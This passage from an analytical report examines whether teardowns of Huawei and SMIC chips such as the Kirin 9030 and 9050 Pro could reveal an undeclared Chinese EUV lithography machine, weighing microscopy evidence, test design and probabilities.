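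Ahmadi and colleagues used production data from a 65 nm radio chip that Texas Instruments made in two factories. Earlier methods were meant to work for any design, while theirs is trained on chips of one design from an approved factory and then tests whether a new chip matches them. This suits the search for an undeclared machine better than sorting chips into "EUV" and "DUV", because nobody has a confirmed EUV chip from SMIC to train on. A laboratory could build a profile from older SMIC chips and look for newer ones that don't fit. But a poor fit would only show that something in the process had changed, which might not be the light used in lithography.

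Helinski and colleagues reported 98.7% accuracy in telling chips from two factories apart. But their 159 chips came from only three lots (batches of wafers), one from the first factory and two from the second, and the program separated the second factory's two lots just as well. The result therefore doesn't establish that the program was detecting differences between factories rather than between lots.

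If every lot has its own character, a program can tell any two lots apart, even if they came from the same factory. The number of lots therefore matters more than the number of chips for a claim about factories. Helinski and colleagues acknowledge that their result may be due to chance for this reason. They also warn that identifying a chip's factory blindly could be harder than telling two known factories apart.

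Samsung's D1z comparison has the same weakness. Measuring a thousand pads on each die would give two very precise roughness values, but they would still describe only two dies.

### What a blind test would need

A proper test would first need manufacturers to disclose which light they used for each layer. The name of the process isn't enough, since even an EUV chip has many DUV layers. Someone outside the laboratories would keep this information from the analysts until they had submitted their conclusions.

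To hide the answers, the organisers would have to remove the package and the die markings, because a code such as K4L2E165YC is enough to look up the chip. Even then, an experienced analyst could recognise TSMC's N5 from its pitches and recall that it uses EUV. The most useful samples are therefore pairs with the same dimensions, such as the two D1z dies, or a design made on N7 and then moved to N6 without a new layout. Each version should come from several lots. The organisers could also include some samples twice to check whether a laboratory gives the same answer both times.

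Analysts would choose their measurements and thresholds in advance, then estimate how likely it is that each layer was made with EUV. They must be allowed to answer "cannot tell", or the test would reward guessing. They should also report the number of exposures and the type of light as separate findings, because a laboratory could be good at identifying one and poor at identifying the other.

At least two laboratories should take part, since even simple measurements can conflict. Chen pointed out in *2nd A15 teardown (TSMC N5) from Angstronomics* that one teardown of the Apple A15 processor appeared to show a minimum pitch above about 40 nm, while another found 28 nm.

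The number of samples needed depends on what the test is meant to show. If half the layers are EUV, a laboratory that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more out of 20 right, so 15 correct answers would be decent evidence of some skill. Showing that false alarms are rare takes many more samples. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance that none of n DUV layers is mistaken for EUV is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for f gives the highest false-alarm rate that is still plausible after a test with no false alarms.

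| DUV layers tested, with no false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These figures assume that the layers are independent. Layers from one process share resists, etches and design rules, so a method that fails on one layer may fail on all of them. Only a few companies have made DUV chips at pitches where EUV would be a plausible alternative, so a test could hardly include enough separate processes to establish a rate of 1%. A good result on TSMC and Samsung chips might not carry over to SMIC's.

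No one appears to have published a test of these signs on chips whose lithography is known. Puschner and colleagues' search for altered logic cells shows that researchers can run such a test on real chips. A first trial on lithography could be small. Old Galaxy S21 phones contain both versions of the D1z die, so a laboratory could buy several of each, hide the markings from its analysts and ask them to sort the dies by their bit line pads.

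## What have teardowns of Huawei's processors shown?

Teardowns of Huawei processors usually identify the foundry and the process generation. TechInsights says its *Exploratory Analysis* of the Kirin 8000 "determines the origin of the foundry and the process node". Public summaries often also include a conclusion about which light the factory used, but it comes mostly from what people already know about export controls.

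### SMIC's first 7 nm chips

In 2022 TechInsights identified SMIC's N+1 process in a MinerVa Bitcoin-mining chip. It classed the process as 7 nm because the logic cells were about as tall and wide as those of other manufacturers' 7 nm processes. The fins, gates and wires were farther apart than on TSMC's N7+ or Intel's 10 nm process. Clarke noted in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* that the public documents left out the M1 pitch, so outsiders could not check how many exposures that layer would have needed. Because SMIC could not buy EUV machines, Clarke inferred that it had used only DUV.

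A mining chip is also easy to make with a new process. TechInsights thought mining was less sensitive than other applications to variation in manufacturing. A phone processor was a harder test, and Huawei released the Kirin 9000S in the Mate 60 Pro in 2023.

TechInsights announced its first results after about 24 hours of work. The die measured 107 mm², 2% more than its predecessor, the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei in 2020 on a 5 nm process. The newer chip was made on an older kind of process, so die area does not indicate which process was used.

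TechInsights attributed the chip to SMIC from "various identifying features on the die", which it did not list publicly. The chip's circuit dimensions were smaller than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but larger than those of 5 nm processes. Further measurements of the gates, fins and lowest wires put it in the 7 nm class. The more specific label, N+2, presumably came from a comparison with the N+1 chip that TechInsights had already examined.

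None of these measurements tested which lithography made the chip. Dan Hutcheson, the company's vice chair, said the chip showed what China's industry had achieved "without EUV lithography tools", but he was describing SMIC's lack of those tools, not a microscope result.

Later figures show that the dimensions of N+2 could have revealed little about which lithography made it. Ahmad and Wagner give the pitches of its successor, N+3, and the percentage by which most of them shrank from N+2. These figures imply that N+2 had a gate pitch of about 63 nm, an M0 pitch of 40 nm, and M1 and M2 pitches of 42 nm. DUV can make all of these with double patterning, and EUV can print them in one exposure.

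### Three rumours of a 5 nm chip

The Kirin 9006C, which Huawei sold in a laptop, was a 5 nm chip made by TSMC, not the Chinese 5 nm chip that people repeatedly expected from Huawei after the Kirin 9000S. Its package dated from 2020, so the laptop contained old stock. Huawei had been among the first customers for TSMC's N5 process, and that business ended late that year, according to Ahmad and Wagner.

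This case shows why analysts have to identify the foundry first. N5 uses EUV, so a perfect test for EUV would have been positive on the Kirin 9006C. Anyone who assumed that a new Huawei product must contain a new Chinese chip would then have concluded that China had a working EUV machine.

SMIC made the other two chips, but not on a 5 nm process. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* reports that the phone contained the Kirin 9020, made on N+2. Before its release, the phone was rumoured to have a 5 nm processor called the Kirin 9100. TechInsights also found that the Kirin X90, in the MateBook Fold laptop, was made on N+2, though it too had been rumoured to be 5 nm.

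Tracing a chip to its factory may become harder. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. If Hua Hong copies the processes closely, a laboratory that matches a chip to N+3 in its database will know the process but not necessarily the factory, and two factories running the same process may use different machines.

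### TechInsights on the Kirin 9030

Huawei's next phone processor, the Kirin 9030 in the Mate 80 series, used a new process. Observers had guessed that the process was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved N+2. In a report dated 8 December 2025, TechInsights called it N+3 and described it as a "scaled extension" of N+2, according to Reuters' *Huawei's latest handset uses improved China-made chip, report shows* (2025). TechInsights found N+3 denser than N+2 but much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

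The result changed as other outlets repeated it. Design & Reuse's *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (2025) cited TechInsights, which had explicitly placed the chip behind 5 nm. TechInsights' own wording may have contributed. A week after its first public summary, its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology".

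TechInsights later published more detailed reports on the Kirin 9030 Pro. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (March 2026) examines the chip's structures and materials with both kinds of electron microscope. A separate process-flow report lists the lithography assigned to each layer. That list is the most direct answer anyone has offered to whether the chip was made with EUV, but only subscribers can see it.

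Accounts of the main changes differ. Saleem, in *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, reports TechInsights' view that the transistors' dimensions, including gate pitch, had hardly improved and that most of the gain came from the wiring. Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch 9.5% smaller than on N+2 and cells 9.5% shorter. By their figures, these changes together reduce the area of a cell by 18%, and the smaller gate pitch accounts for half of that reduction.

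The disagreement doesn't affect which lithography could have made the gates. At either 57 or 63 nm, they are too fine for a single DUV exposure, but double patterning can produce them.

### Do the fins follow one grid?

Ahmad and Wagner's June 2026 teardown is the fullest public evidence on how SMIC patterned N+3. Their argument about the fins starts with a cross-section of the processor cores. Each logic cell has one pair of fins for its n-type transistors and another for its p-type ones. The two fins in a pair are about 32 nm apart, and the distance from one pair to the next alternates between 78 and 88 nm. One full cycle is therefore 32 + 78 + 32 + 88 = 230 nm, which agrees with the measured cell height of 228 nm.

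They considered two ways to make this pattern:

- **Mandrels at two spacings.** The factory prints mandrels alternately 110 and 120 nm apart. Each mandrel leaves two fins 32 nm apart, one from each sidewall, so the gaps between pairs are 110 − 32 = 78 nm and 120 − 32 = 88 nm. This needs only double patterning.
- **One even grid.** The factory prints mandrels at an even pitch of 128 nm and uses SAQP to put a fin every 32 nm across the whole die. It then removes the fins that the circuit doesn't need.

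Considered alone, the logic cells fit the two-spacing method, though Ahmad and Wagner call that method complex and unusual. They chose the even grid after examining a block of memory, whose eight-transistor cells have a more complicated arrangement of fins. They reasoned that logic and memory should share one base grid, and that dividing 128 nm by four could produce both patterns.

Their text gives the conclusion and a diagram but no calculation, but the grid can be checked against the published dimensions. If an even grid runs beneath every row of cells, each row's height must be a whole number of steps. Memory rows alternate in orientation, so their pattern repeats every two rows, or 2 × 406 = 812 nm. The table uses a step of 32.5 nm, which fits the heights better than 32 nm does.

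| Measured distance | Length | Steps of 32.5 nm | Nearest whole number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a logic cell | 228 nm | 7.02 | 7 (227.5 nm) |
| Two rows of memory | 812 nm | 24.98 | 25 (812.5 nm) |
| Smaller gap between pairs of fins | 78 nm | 2.40 | 2 (65 nm) |
| Larger gap between pairs of fins | 88 nm | 2.71 | 3 (97.5 nm) |
| Both gaps together | 166 nm | 5.11 | 5 (162.5 nm) |

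The row heights fit well. They imply a printed pitch of about 130 nm, close enough to 128 nm for measurements of this kind. But the M0 wires run parallel to the fins and also have a pitch of 32.5 nm. SMIC may have chosen the row heights to suit the wires, in which case the fit would be weak evidence about the fins.

The gaps fit much less well. On an even grid they should be about 65 and 97.5 nm, so the measured values are off by 13 and 9.5 nm, far more than ordinary pitch walking would cause. Mandrels at two spacings match the gaps exactly, but this doesn't test the idea, because the spacings of 110 and 120 nm come from those same gaps. The published numbers make SAQP a plausible explanation for the fins but don't establish it.

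DUV can easily print the mandrels for either method, since all the spacings are above 100 nm. It could probably also print the openings through which unwanted fins are removed. On a seven-step grid with four fins kept in each cell, the factory has to remove one fin from one gap and two from the other. The centres of the openings for these gaps are 3.5 steps, or about 114 nm, apart. Ahmad and Wagner's figures for the rounded tops of the fins imply a width of about 5 nm, which leaves roughly 27 nm between neighbours. If the edge of an opening is meant to fall midway between two fins, it can be off by about 13 nm before it touches the wrong fin.

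EUV is a third possible explanation for the gaps, since a single exposure could put fins 32, 78 and 88 nm apart without any grid. However, a factory that acquired a few EUV machines would probably still make its fins with DUV, as Samsung did at 7 nm. The fins would then look the same whether or not SMIC had EUV, so even an accurate reconstruction of them provides very little evidence for or against a hidden EUV machine.

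### The lowest wires

The M0 wires are better evidence, because a factory with EUV could print them directly at their pitch of 32.5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner judge them consistent with SAQP. Part of their reasoning is that M0 is too fine for a single round of spacers on a DUV print, "so SMIC cascades a second spacer step". This argument assumes that SMIC used DUV, so it can't count as evidence for it.

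The wire widths do not depend on that assumption. Ahmad and Wagner could read the widths only coarsely, and they describe four groups of them as alternating between 21.5 and 24 nm. In SAQP, a small error in the thickness of the second film is enough to produce such an alternation.

The difference of 2.5 nm is probably real. The close-up of the wiring is 562.5 nm wide, enough for about two and a half cells with five signal wires each, or 12 wires. If each measured width has a random error of 1 nm, the difference between the average widths of two groups of six wires has an error of √(2/6), or 0.58 nm, and 2.5 nm is more than four times that. Separating four groups is much harder because, with three wires in each, only differences above about 1.6 nm would stand out. A pattern that repeats every four lines would be the best evidence of SAQP, but it could easily go undetected in one such image.

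An alternation between two widths also has more than one possible cause. SADP could produce it from mandrels at 65 nm pitch, which DUV can print with two interleaved exposures. The layout could also produce it if SMIC printed the wires in a single exposure slightly out of focus.

The published dimensions suggest a way to tell whether the layout or the spacers made the wire widths alternate. The power wires are 55 nm wide, almost the same as two signal wires plus the insulation between them (2 × 22.75 + 9.75 = 55.25 nm). Each power wire therefore seems to occupy two tracks of a regular grid, and each cell seven. If the spacers make wide and narrow tracks alternate across the whole grid, then because seven is odd, a cell whose signal wires run wide, narrow, wide, narrow, wide must have a neighbour that runs narrow, wide, narrow, wide, narrow. A layout effect would give both cells the same sequence.

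A flip between neighbouring rows would therefore be good evidence that SMIC used spacers. Finding no flip would be harder to interpret, because SMIC could have fitted its mandrels to each cell instead of to a continuous grid. Ahmad and Wagner don't report whether the sequence flips.

They also noticed that the M0 trenches narrow more towards the bottom than the M1 and M2 trenches, with a bright foot where the barrier film has collected. They attribute this to the trenches' tight pitch and depth. Etching and filling would cause the same problem after an EUV exposure, so the shape doesn't help to identify which light was used.

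M1 has a pitch of 38 nm and M2 a pitch of 40 nm, and Ahmad and Wagner judge both consistent with SADP. The M1 pitch equals the working limit for double patterning with DUV (half of 76 nm), as might be expected from a factory without EUV, but it may reflect the layout rather than the limits of SMIC's machines. SMIC puts three M1 wires over every two gates, and two-thirds of the 57 nm gate pitch is also 38 nm. TSMC's N6 has the same gate pitch and uses EUV.

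M3 has a pitch of 44 nm. M4 to M6 have pitches of 80 to 82 nm, just coarse enough for one DUV exposure. Ahmad and Wagner say that leading manufacturers in general design these layers around that limit, so this isn't distinctive either.

### From quadruple patterning to "no EUV"

Ahmad and Wagner write that "SMIC's density gain does not come from EUV". Tom's Hardware called density above N6's without EUV "an indisputable technological achievement". The density is a calculation from measured cells. The absence of EUV is the end of a longer argument, and each step has different support:

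1. SMIC formed the finest wires, and perhaps the fins, with spacers. The measurements support this, more strongly for the wires.
2. SMIC therefore did not print those lines directly with EUV. This follows from the first step.
3. SMIC printed the mandrels with DUV. No measurement shows this, but it is very likely, because at a pitch near 130 nm EUV would bring little benefit for a lot of money.
4. SMIC used DUV for every other layer and for all the cuts. The published measurements don't show this.

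The gap is in the fourth step, because a factory can use SAQP on one layer and EUV on another, as Samsung did. The table below summarizes the public evidence.

| Part of the N+3 chip | Pitch | Ahmad and Wagner's reading | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 30–32 nm | SAQP | Whether the grid is even; which light cut the fins |
| Gates | 57 nm | None stated | Light and number of exposures |
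| M0 | 32.5 nm | SAQP | Which light cut the wires |
| M1, M2 | 38 and 40 nm | SADP | Whether one EUV exposure printed them; which light made any cuts |
| M3 | 44 nm | None stated | Light and number of exposures |
| Contacts and vias | Not given | None stated | Light and number of exposures |
| M4–M6 | 80–82 nm | None stated | Little, since one DUV exposure is enough |

The teardowns leave some questions open, including which lithography made the cuts and vias. A small number of EUV machines would most likely be used for these features, which are also the ones that a few cross-sections show least well. Images of whole layers from above could narrow the possibilities.

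Ahmad and Wagner were more cautious about TSMC's N6. They assigned none of its layers to EUV, although they knew the process used it. The N+3 slices came from the same laboratory and were made by the same method, but the analysts' knowledge of the factory was different.

Export bans have covered EUV since its introduction, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, and an EUV machine is very large and needs constant service. It was therefore reasonable to assume that SMIC had none when judging how good its engineers are. But that assumption can't help determine whether SMIC has a hidden machine, because it already assumes it doesn't.

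As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an analyst is certain to find SAQP on M0 if SMIC has no EUV, but has only a 40% chance of finding it if SMIC uses EUV on some layer, because SMIC might then have printed M0 directly. Finding SAQP in the micrographs then multiplies the odds that SMIC uses EUV by 0.4.

| Probability of some EUV before the teardown | Probability after finding SAQP on M0 |
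|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 29% |

After seeing these images, a reader who was already confident that SMIC has no EUV machine becomes slightly more confident, but one who thought the chances were even still has serious doubts. The 40% figure is a guess, and the Intel 4 example suggests that it could be higher. At 80%, an even chance that SMIC has an EUV machine would fall only to 44%.

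SMIC probably made the Kirin 9030 without EUV, but most of the confidence in that comes from export records and the lack of any known EUV machine it could have used. By themselves, the public measurements support the narrower conclusion that SMIC very likely did not print the M0 wires with a single EUV exposure.

### The stacked Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei introduced the Kirin 9050 Pro on 7 September 2026 in a folding phone, the Mate XT 2. The chip has two stacked layers of circuits, which Huawei says increase its density without relying on finer manufacturing, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026).

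The analysis group Kurnal Insights published the first die photographs of the Kirin 9050 Pro on 30 September. They show two dies, each 11.13 × 10.84 mm, one mainly for computing and the other for memory. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) in *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), the social media user @Taog_1575 concluded from the photographs that SMIC made the computing die on its N+3 process and the memory die on N+2.

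A photograph of a whole die can't resolve wires 32.5 nm apart, but it can show the area of a cache block of known capacity, which is one clue to the process. Ahmad and Wagner found that a 128 KiB block of last-level cache measured 0.0477 mm² on the N+2 Kirin 9020 and 0.0392 mm² on the N+3 Kirin 9030. If the blocks are square, their sides are about 218 and 198 µm long, a difference easily seen with an ordinary light microscope. IT Home doesn't say whether @Taog_1575 used this method. It would distinguish two generations of process but not two kinds of light, and Huawei could also change a block's size by redesigning it.

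The technology channel Geekerwan went further and had a laboratory cut the chip open. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, Bùi's account of that work, reports the same two processes but says neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed them. The account may not be independent evidence, since Bùi also draws on Kurnal's photographs, and it gives no fin or wire pitches.

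Most of the detail in the teardowns is about how the two dies are stacked. Copper contacts join the dies' wiring, and Geekerwan counted about 80,000 vertical connections through the lower die, which take up about 8% of its usable area. In the fastest processor core, most of the computing circuits are on the upper die, with their caches directly below. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits and questions how much logic Huawei has really stacked.

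The density Huawei reports for its new chip doesn't require finer lithography. He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, gave about 155 million transistors per square millimetre for the Kirin 9030 Pro and 238 million for the new chip, a rise of roughly 55%. The new chip has two layers in the same footprint, so they average 119 million each, less than the older chip's single layer. Ahmad and Wagner calculated 113 million for N+3, so Huawei evidently counts differently, but its two figures are comparable as long as it used the same method for both.

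Neither TechInsights nor SemiAnalysis appears to have published a process analysis of the Kirin 9050 Pro by early December 2026. A laboratory looking for signs of EUV would have to examine two dies bonded with their wiring sides together. To see the lowest layers face-on, it could grind the silicon off the back of each die, as Puschner and colleagues did with their test chips. This would expose the fins and the finest wires before the coarser wiring and the copper joints, but the laboratory would probably need a separate copy of the chip for each die.

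## Could a teardown expose an undeclared EUV tool after the fact?

No public evidence shows that a Chinese EUV machine has made a chip, so a laboratory may have nothing to find yet. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. The team included former ASML engineers, who reverse-engineered the company's machines, and it used parts salvaged from older ASML machines. When Reuters published the report in December 2025, the prototype was producing EUV light but had made no working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* still listed a first exposed wafer among the milestones to watch for.

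Reuters learned about the machine from people who knew the project, not from a teardown. Some recruits received identity cards in false names, and Huawei, which coordinates much of the work, keeps its teams apart. Asia Times pointed out that the Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, attacked the report but did not deny that the laboratory exists.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype 15 W EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 W, according to Asia Times, while ASML's sources can deliver close to 600 W. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reported that experts doubted China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. That is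 more pessimistic than Reuters' sources, but the two forecasts are partly about different things, because a machine far too slow to be commercially viable could still make working chips.

Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026). IT之家 dates the meeting to 29 September, while Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Highlights Continuous Innovation, Securing Competitive Edge Through Technological Breakthroughs* (2026) dates it to 3 October. Yu's remark is weak evidence, because Huawei would probably say the same if it had a secret machine. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) also describes the Kirin 9030 as a DUV chip, but the free summary doesn't explain how the analysts know.

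### Five links in a chain

To expose a hidden machine from its products, five things have to go right:

1. A chip made with the machine reaches a laboratory.
2. The factory used EUV in a way that left a difference in the finished chip.
3. The laboratory examines the layer with that difference.
4. The analysts can rule out DUV and any other method of making the same pattern.
5. They can rule out imported chips, old stock and machines that the factory has openly declared.

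As an invented example, if each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). For the fourth link, 80% is generous, because nobody has published a method that reliably tells EUV from DUV on a finished chip. At 20% for that link, the overall chance falls to 8%. Because every link must hold, better microscopes alone would not help much if the chip never left a government building.

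### Getting the right chip

Anyone can buy a phone to tear down, but processors for data centres are harder to get. Huawei denies launching its Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and heise online's *Surprise* found no official documentation for it. TechInsights still managed to buy an accelerator card containing one. It would have had little chance of getting a chip that stayed inside a weapon, a state laboratory or the factory itself, and a government that wanted to hide its first EUV machine could reserve the machine's chips for such uses.

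Even when a chip is on sale, a laboratory may buy a copy that never went through the EUV machine. Suppose a slow machine exposes one wafer an hour and runs for 8,000 hours a year. A wafer holds about 450 dies the size of the Kirin 9030. If the factory uses the machine for one layer, it can process 8,000 wafers a year, or 3.6 million dies before losses to defects. Using it for four layers cuts that to 2,000 wafers, or 900,000 dies.

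Suppose the factory makes 20 million dies of this design a year and uses DUV for the rest. The calculation used for rare defects then gives the number of phones a laboratory would have to examine.

| EUV layers per chip | Share of dies with EUV | Phones needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 16 |
| 4 | 4.5% | 66 |

The phones would also have to come from many different production batches, because a shop's stock may all come from one batch. The analysts would not know in advance which chips to study closely, and no laboratory has published a full process analysis of anywhere near 66 chips. A quick first test that sorts the dies into groups would help. But if all the dies look the same, the laboratory can't tell whether the factory used EUV on all of them, on none of them, or on some without leaving a visible difference.

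A factory that mixed the two methods would have to qualify two versions of a layer and make sure that both perform alike. Samsung sold two versions of one memory generation, but they were different dies with different markings. A factory that wanted to avoid detection would have to use the same design for both versions.

China has also made it riskier to deal with TechInsights, the best-known teardown laboratory. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce put the company on its unreliable entity list, which bars organisations and people in China from doing business with TechInsights or giving it information. The listing came within a week of TechInsights' public statement on the Ascend 910C, the next in Huawei's line of AI processors.

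The listing did not stop TechInsights from getting a Kirin 9030, which it identified two months later. A laboratory can buy phones through resellers or outside China. The listing may matter more for data-centre equipment, where a seller has few customers and buyers may have to identify themselves. SemiAnalysis and other laboratories can take over some of the work, but TechInsights' database of earlier chips is harder to replace.

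### Where the difference would be

The first factories to use EUV commercially used it sparingly. TSMC's N7+ had four EUV layers, and Samsung's first memory die with EUV had one EUV mask. A Chinese factory with its first EUV machine would have even more reason to limit its use. With equally good optics, a 15 W source would take 40 times as long as a 600 W source to deliver the same dose, and a 100 W source would take six times as long. The factory would probably reserve EUV for cuts and vias.

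The fins and wires could then stay as they are on N+3. A laboratory that examined only those would correctly find SAQP but miss the EUV layers. To find them, it would also have to image the vias and the ends of the wires from above, ideally on chips made before and after the suspected change.

A crude machine might be easier to detect than a good one. A factory short of light has a reason to lower the dose, and because roughness varies inversely with the square root of the dose, halving the dose would make edges about 41% rougher. Poor mirrors would blur the image and add to the roughness. Reuters' sources say the Shenzhen machine lags mainly because the team has struggled to get optics like those of Zeiss, ASML's German supplier. Such mirrors must be so smooth that heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* compares their largest bump to a toy car on a mirror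 the size of the Earth.

The holes in an early Chinese EUV chip might be less even than those in a TSMC chip. But the factory would throw away the worst chips before sale, and a badly adjusted DUV process can also make ragged holes.

An unfamiliar trace could come from a new DUV machine. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion machine, code-named Mount Everest, since September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. China planned to build about five such machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Their distortion patterns and alignment marks may differ from ASML's, and an analyst who recognised neither could easily suspect EUV. But *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the main Chinese machine uses Zeiss lenses meant only for ASML, so its optics may look familiar.

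Older machines can also change. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories use outside engineers and grey-market parts to keep ASML equipment running. If a repair alters how a DUV machine places its patterns, chips made before and after the repair will differ even though the factory hasn't added a machine.

Even clear proof of EUV would not show that the machine was in China. TSMC made the original Ascend 910, as well as the Kirin 9006C in Huawei's laptop. It made the Ascend on N7+, an EUV process, according to TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis*.

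A positive result will change meaning again if China openly puts an EUV machine into production. EUV layers in an SMIC chip would then not be enough to suggest an undeclared machine, and an analyst would have to show that the layers did not come from the declared one. That would require traces that identify the individual machine, which nobody has yet recovered from a finished chip.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's AI processors

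The strongest precedent for exposing a chip's hidden origin concerned its manufacturer, not its lithography. US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since September 2020, and observers assumed that SMIC made the Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* described photographs of the die under a headline that credited it to SMIC.

TechInsights bought one of Huawei's Atlas 300T A2 accelerator cards and ground down its processor. In October 2024, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* reported, citing people familiar with the teardown, that TSMC had made the die. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and had contacted the US Commerce Department about the matter. Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect.

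The teardown did not show how or when Huawei had got the die. heise online considered three explanations:

- Huawei had stockpiled the chips before the ban.
- TSMC was still making them, directly or through another company.
- SMIC had copied TSMC's process more exactly than anyone expected.

heise online also noted that no front company could have ordered a chip much like the Ascend 910 without TSMC recognising it, so the 910B would have to be an extensive redesign. The earlier photographs are consistent with that, since they showed fewer cores and other significant differences.

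Commercial records then helped identify who had ordered the die, which could not be learned from the silicon. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, according to people who spoke to Reuters. In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on its trade blacklist (South China Morning Post, *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*, 2025). On the same day it announced stricter rules on how foundries must check their customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2025).

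TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025) cited an estimate that TSMC had made nearly three million chips of the matching design. US rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so the penalty could exceed $1 billion. Notebookcheck later wrote that TSMC had paid such a fine, but Reuters had reported only that it might have to.

In October 2025 TechInsights said it had also found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Notebookcheck reported TSMC's reply that they were the same die TechInsights had analysed a year earlier. If so, the second teardown showed that old chips were still being used, and it would be wrong to date their manufacture by the 910C's release.

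### Why a machine is harder to identify than a foundry

TechInsights could compare the Ascend 910B with chips that TSMC had certainly made, such as the original Ascend 910, whose analysis it had listed by July 2024. It could also compare the 910B with SMIC's process, which it knew from the Kirin 9000S. But there is no confirmed example of an SMIC layer printed with EUV to use in the same way.

A foundry also leaves many more clues. Each foundry chooses its own fin shapes, cell dimensions, metals, films and etches, and those choices affect every layer. If ten independent features were each twice as likely on a TSMC chip as on an SMIC one, finding all ten would multiply the odds in favour of TSMC by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The kind of light affects far fewer features, and only on the layers where the factory used it. SMIC could add an EUV machine and keep nearly everything else that identifies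 a chip as its own.

A claim that an SMIC chip was made with EUV would also be harder for others to check than the claim that TSMC made the 910B die. TSMC has order books and must answer to American and Taiwanese authorities, so investigators could trace the die to a customer. An analyst who reported EUV would have no comparable record to cite. SMIC could deny the finding, and other laboratories might disagree about the images. The report might still be a reason to look harder at spare parts, travelling engineers and factory buildings.

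### From exposure to finding

An advanced chip takes roughly three to four months to make, then another month or two to package and test. The finest patterns come early, so most of this time passes after any EUV exposure of the lowest layers. Assembling phones and building up stock for a launch might take another month or two.

The Kirin 9030 shows how long the rest can take. Huawei launched the Mate 80 series in late November 2025, and TechInsights identified the chip's process in a report dated 8 December. TechInsights published a detailed process analysis in March 2026, and SemiAnalysis published its teardown in June. The table adds those intervals to the rough production times.

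| Stage | Time for this stage | Months since exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the wafer | 3–4 months | 3–4 |
| Packaging and testing | 1–2 months | 4–6 |
| Phone assembly and stock for the launch | 1–2 months | 5–8 |
| Identification of the process | 2 weeks after launch | 5.5–8.5 |
| Detailed process analysis | about 4 months after launch | 9–12 |
| Second laboratory's public teardown | nearly 7 months after launch | 12–15 |

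If a Chinese factory began using an EUV machine for phone chips in January 2028, a detailed analysis could therefore be ready between October 2028 and January 2029. This fast case assumes that the laboratory gets the right chip, studies the right layer and needs no further samples for comparison.

The AI processors took longer to identify. Bloomberg cites a Washington think tank that had spotted the Ascend 910B in servers as early as 2022, so roughly two years passed before TechInsights identified the die. The 910C took less time. Mass shipments began earlier in 2025, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*, and TechInsights (2025) said on 25 August that it had completed its first analyses. Subscribers had the results more than a month before the public statement.

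None of these intervals includes the period before a factory sells anything. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial EUV processes came in 2018 and 2019. China may need much less time because it can learn from existing machines, but it could still spend years exposing test wafers that no outsider sees. A teardown therefore can't give warning of a machine under development.

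Finished chips last in storage, so a laboratory can keep several copies of each new processor and re-examine them if someone develops a better test, or if China declares an EUV machine and chips made with it provide a reference. Analysts could then work backwards through the stored samples to estimate when the factory first used EUV. Someone has to buy the phones containing these processors while they are still on sale and record where each came from.

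### How much should a suspicious sign change one's mind?

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a chip has EUV layers from an undeclared machine. The analyst then finds a sign, perhaps a change in the roughness of the vias, that is four times as likely in a chip made with EUV as in one made without it. The odds rise to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. A second, independent sign that is ten times as likely with EUV raises the odds to 40 to 19, or about 68%.

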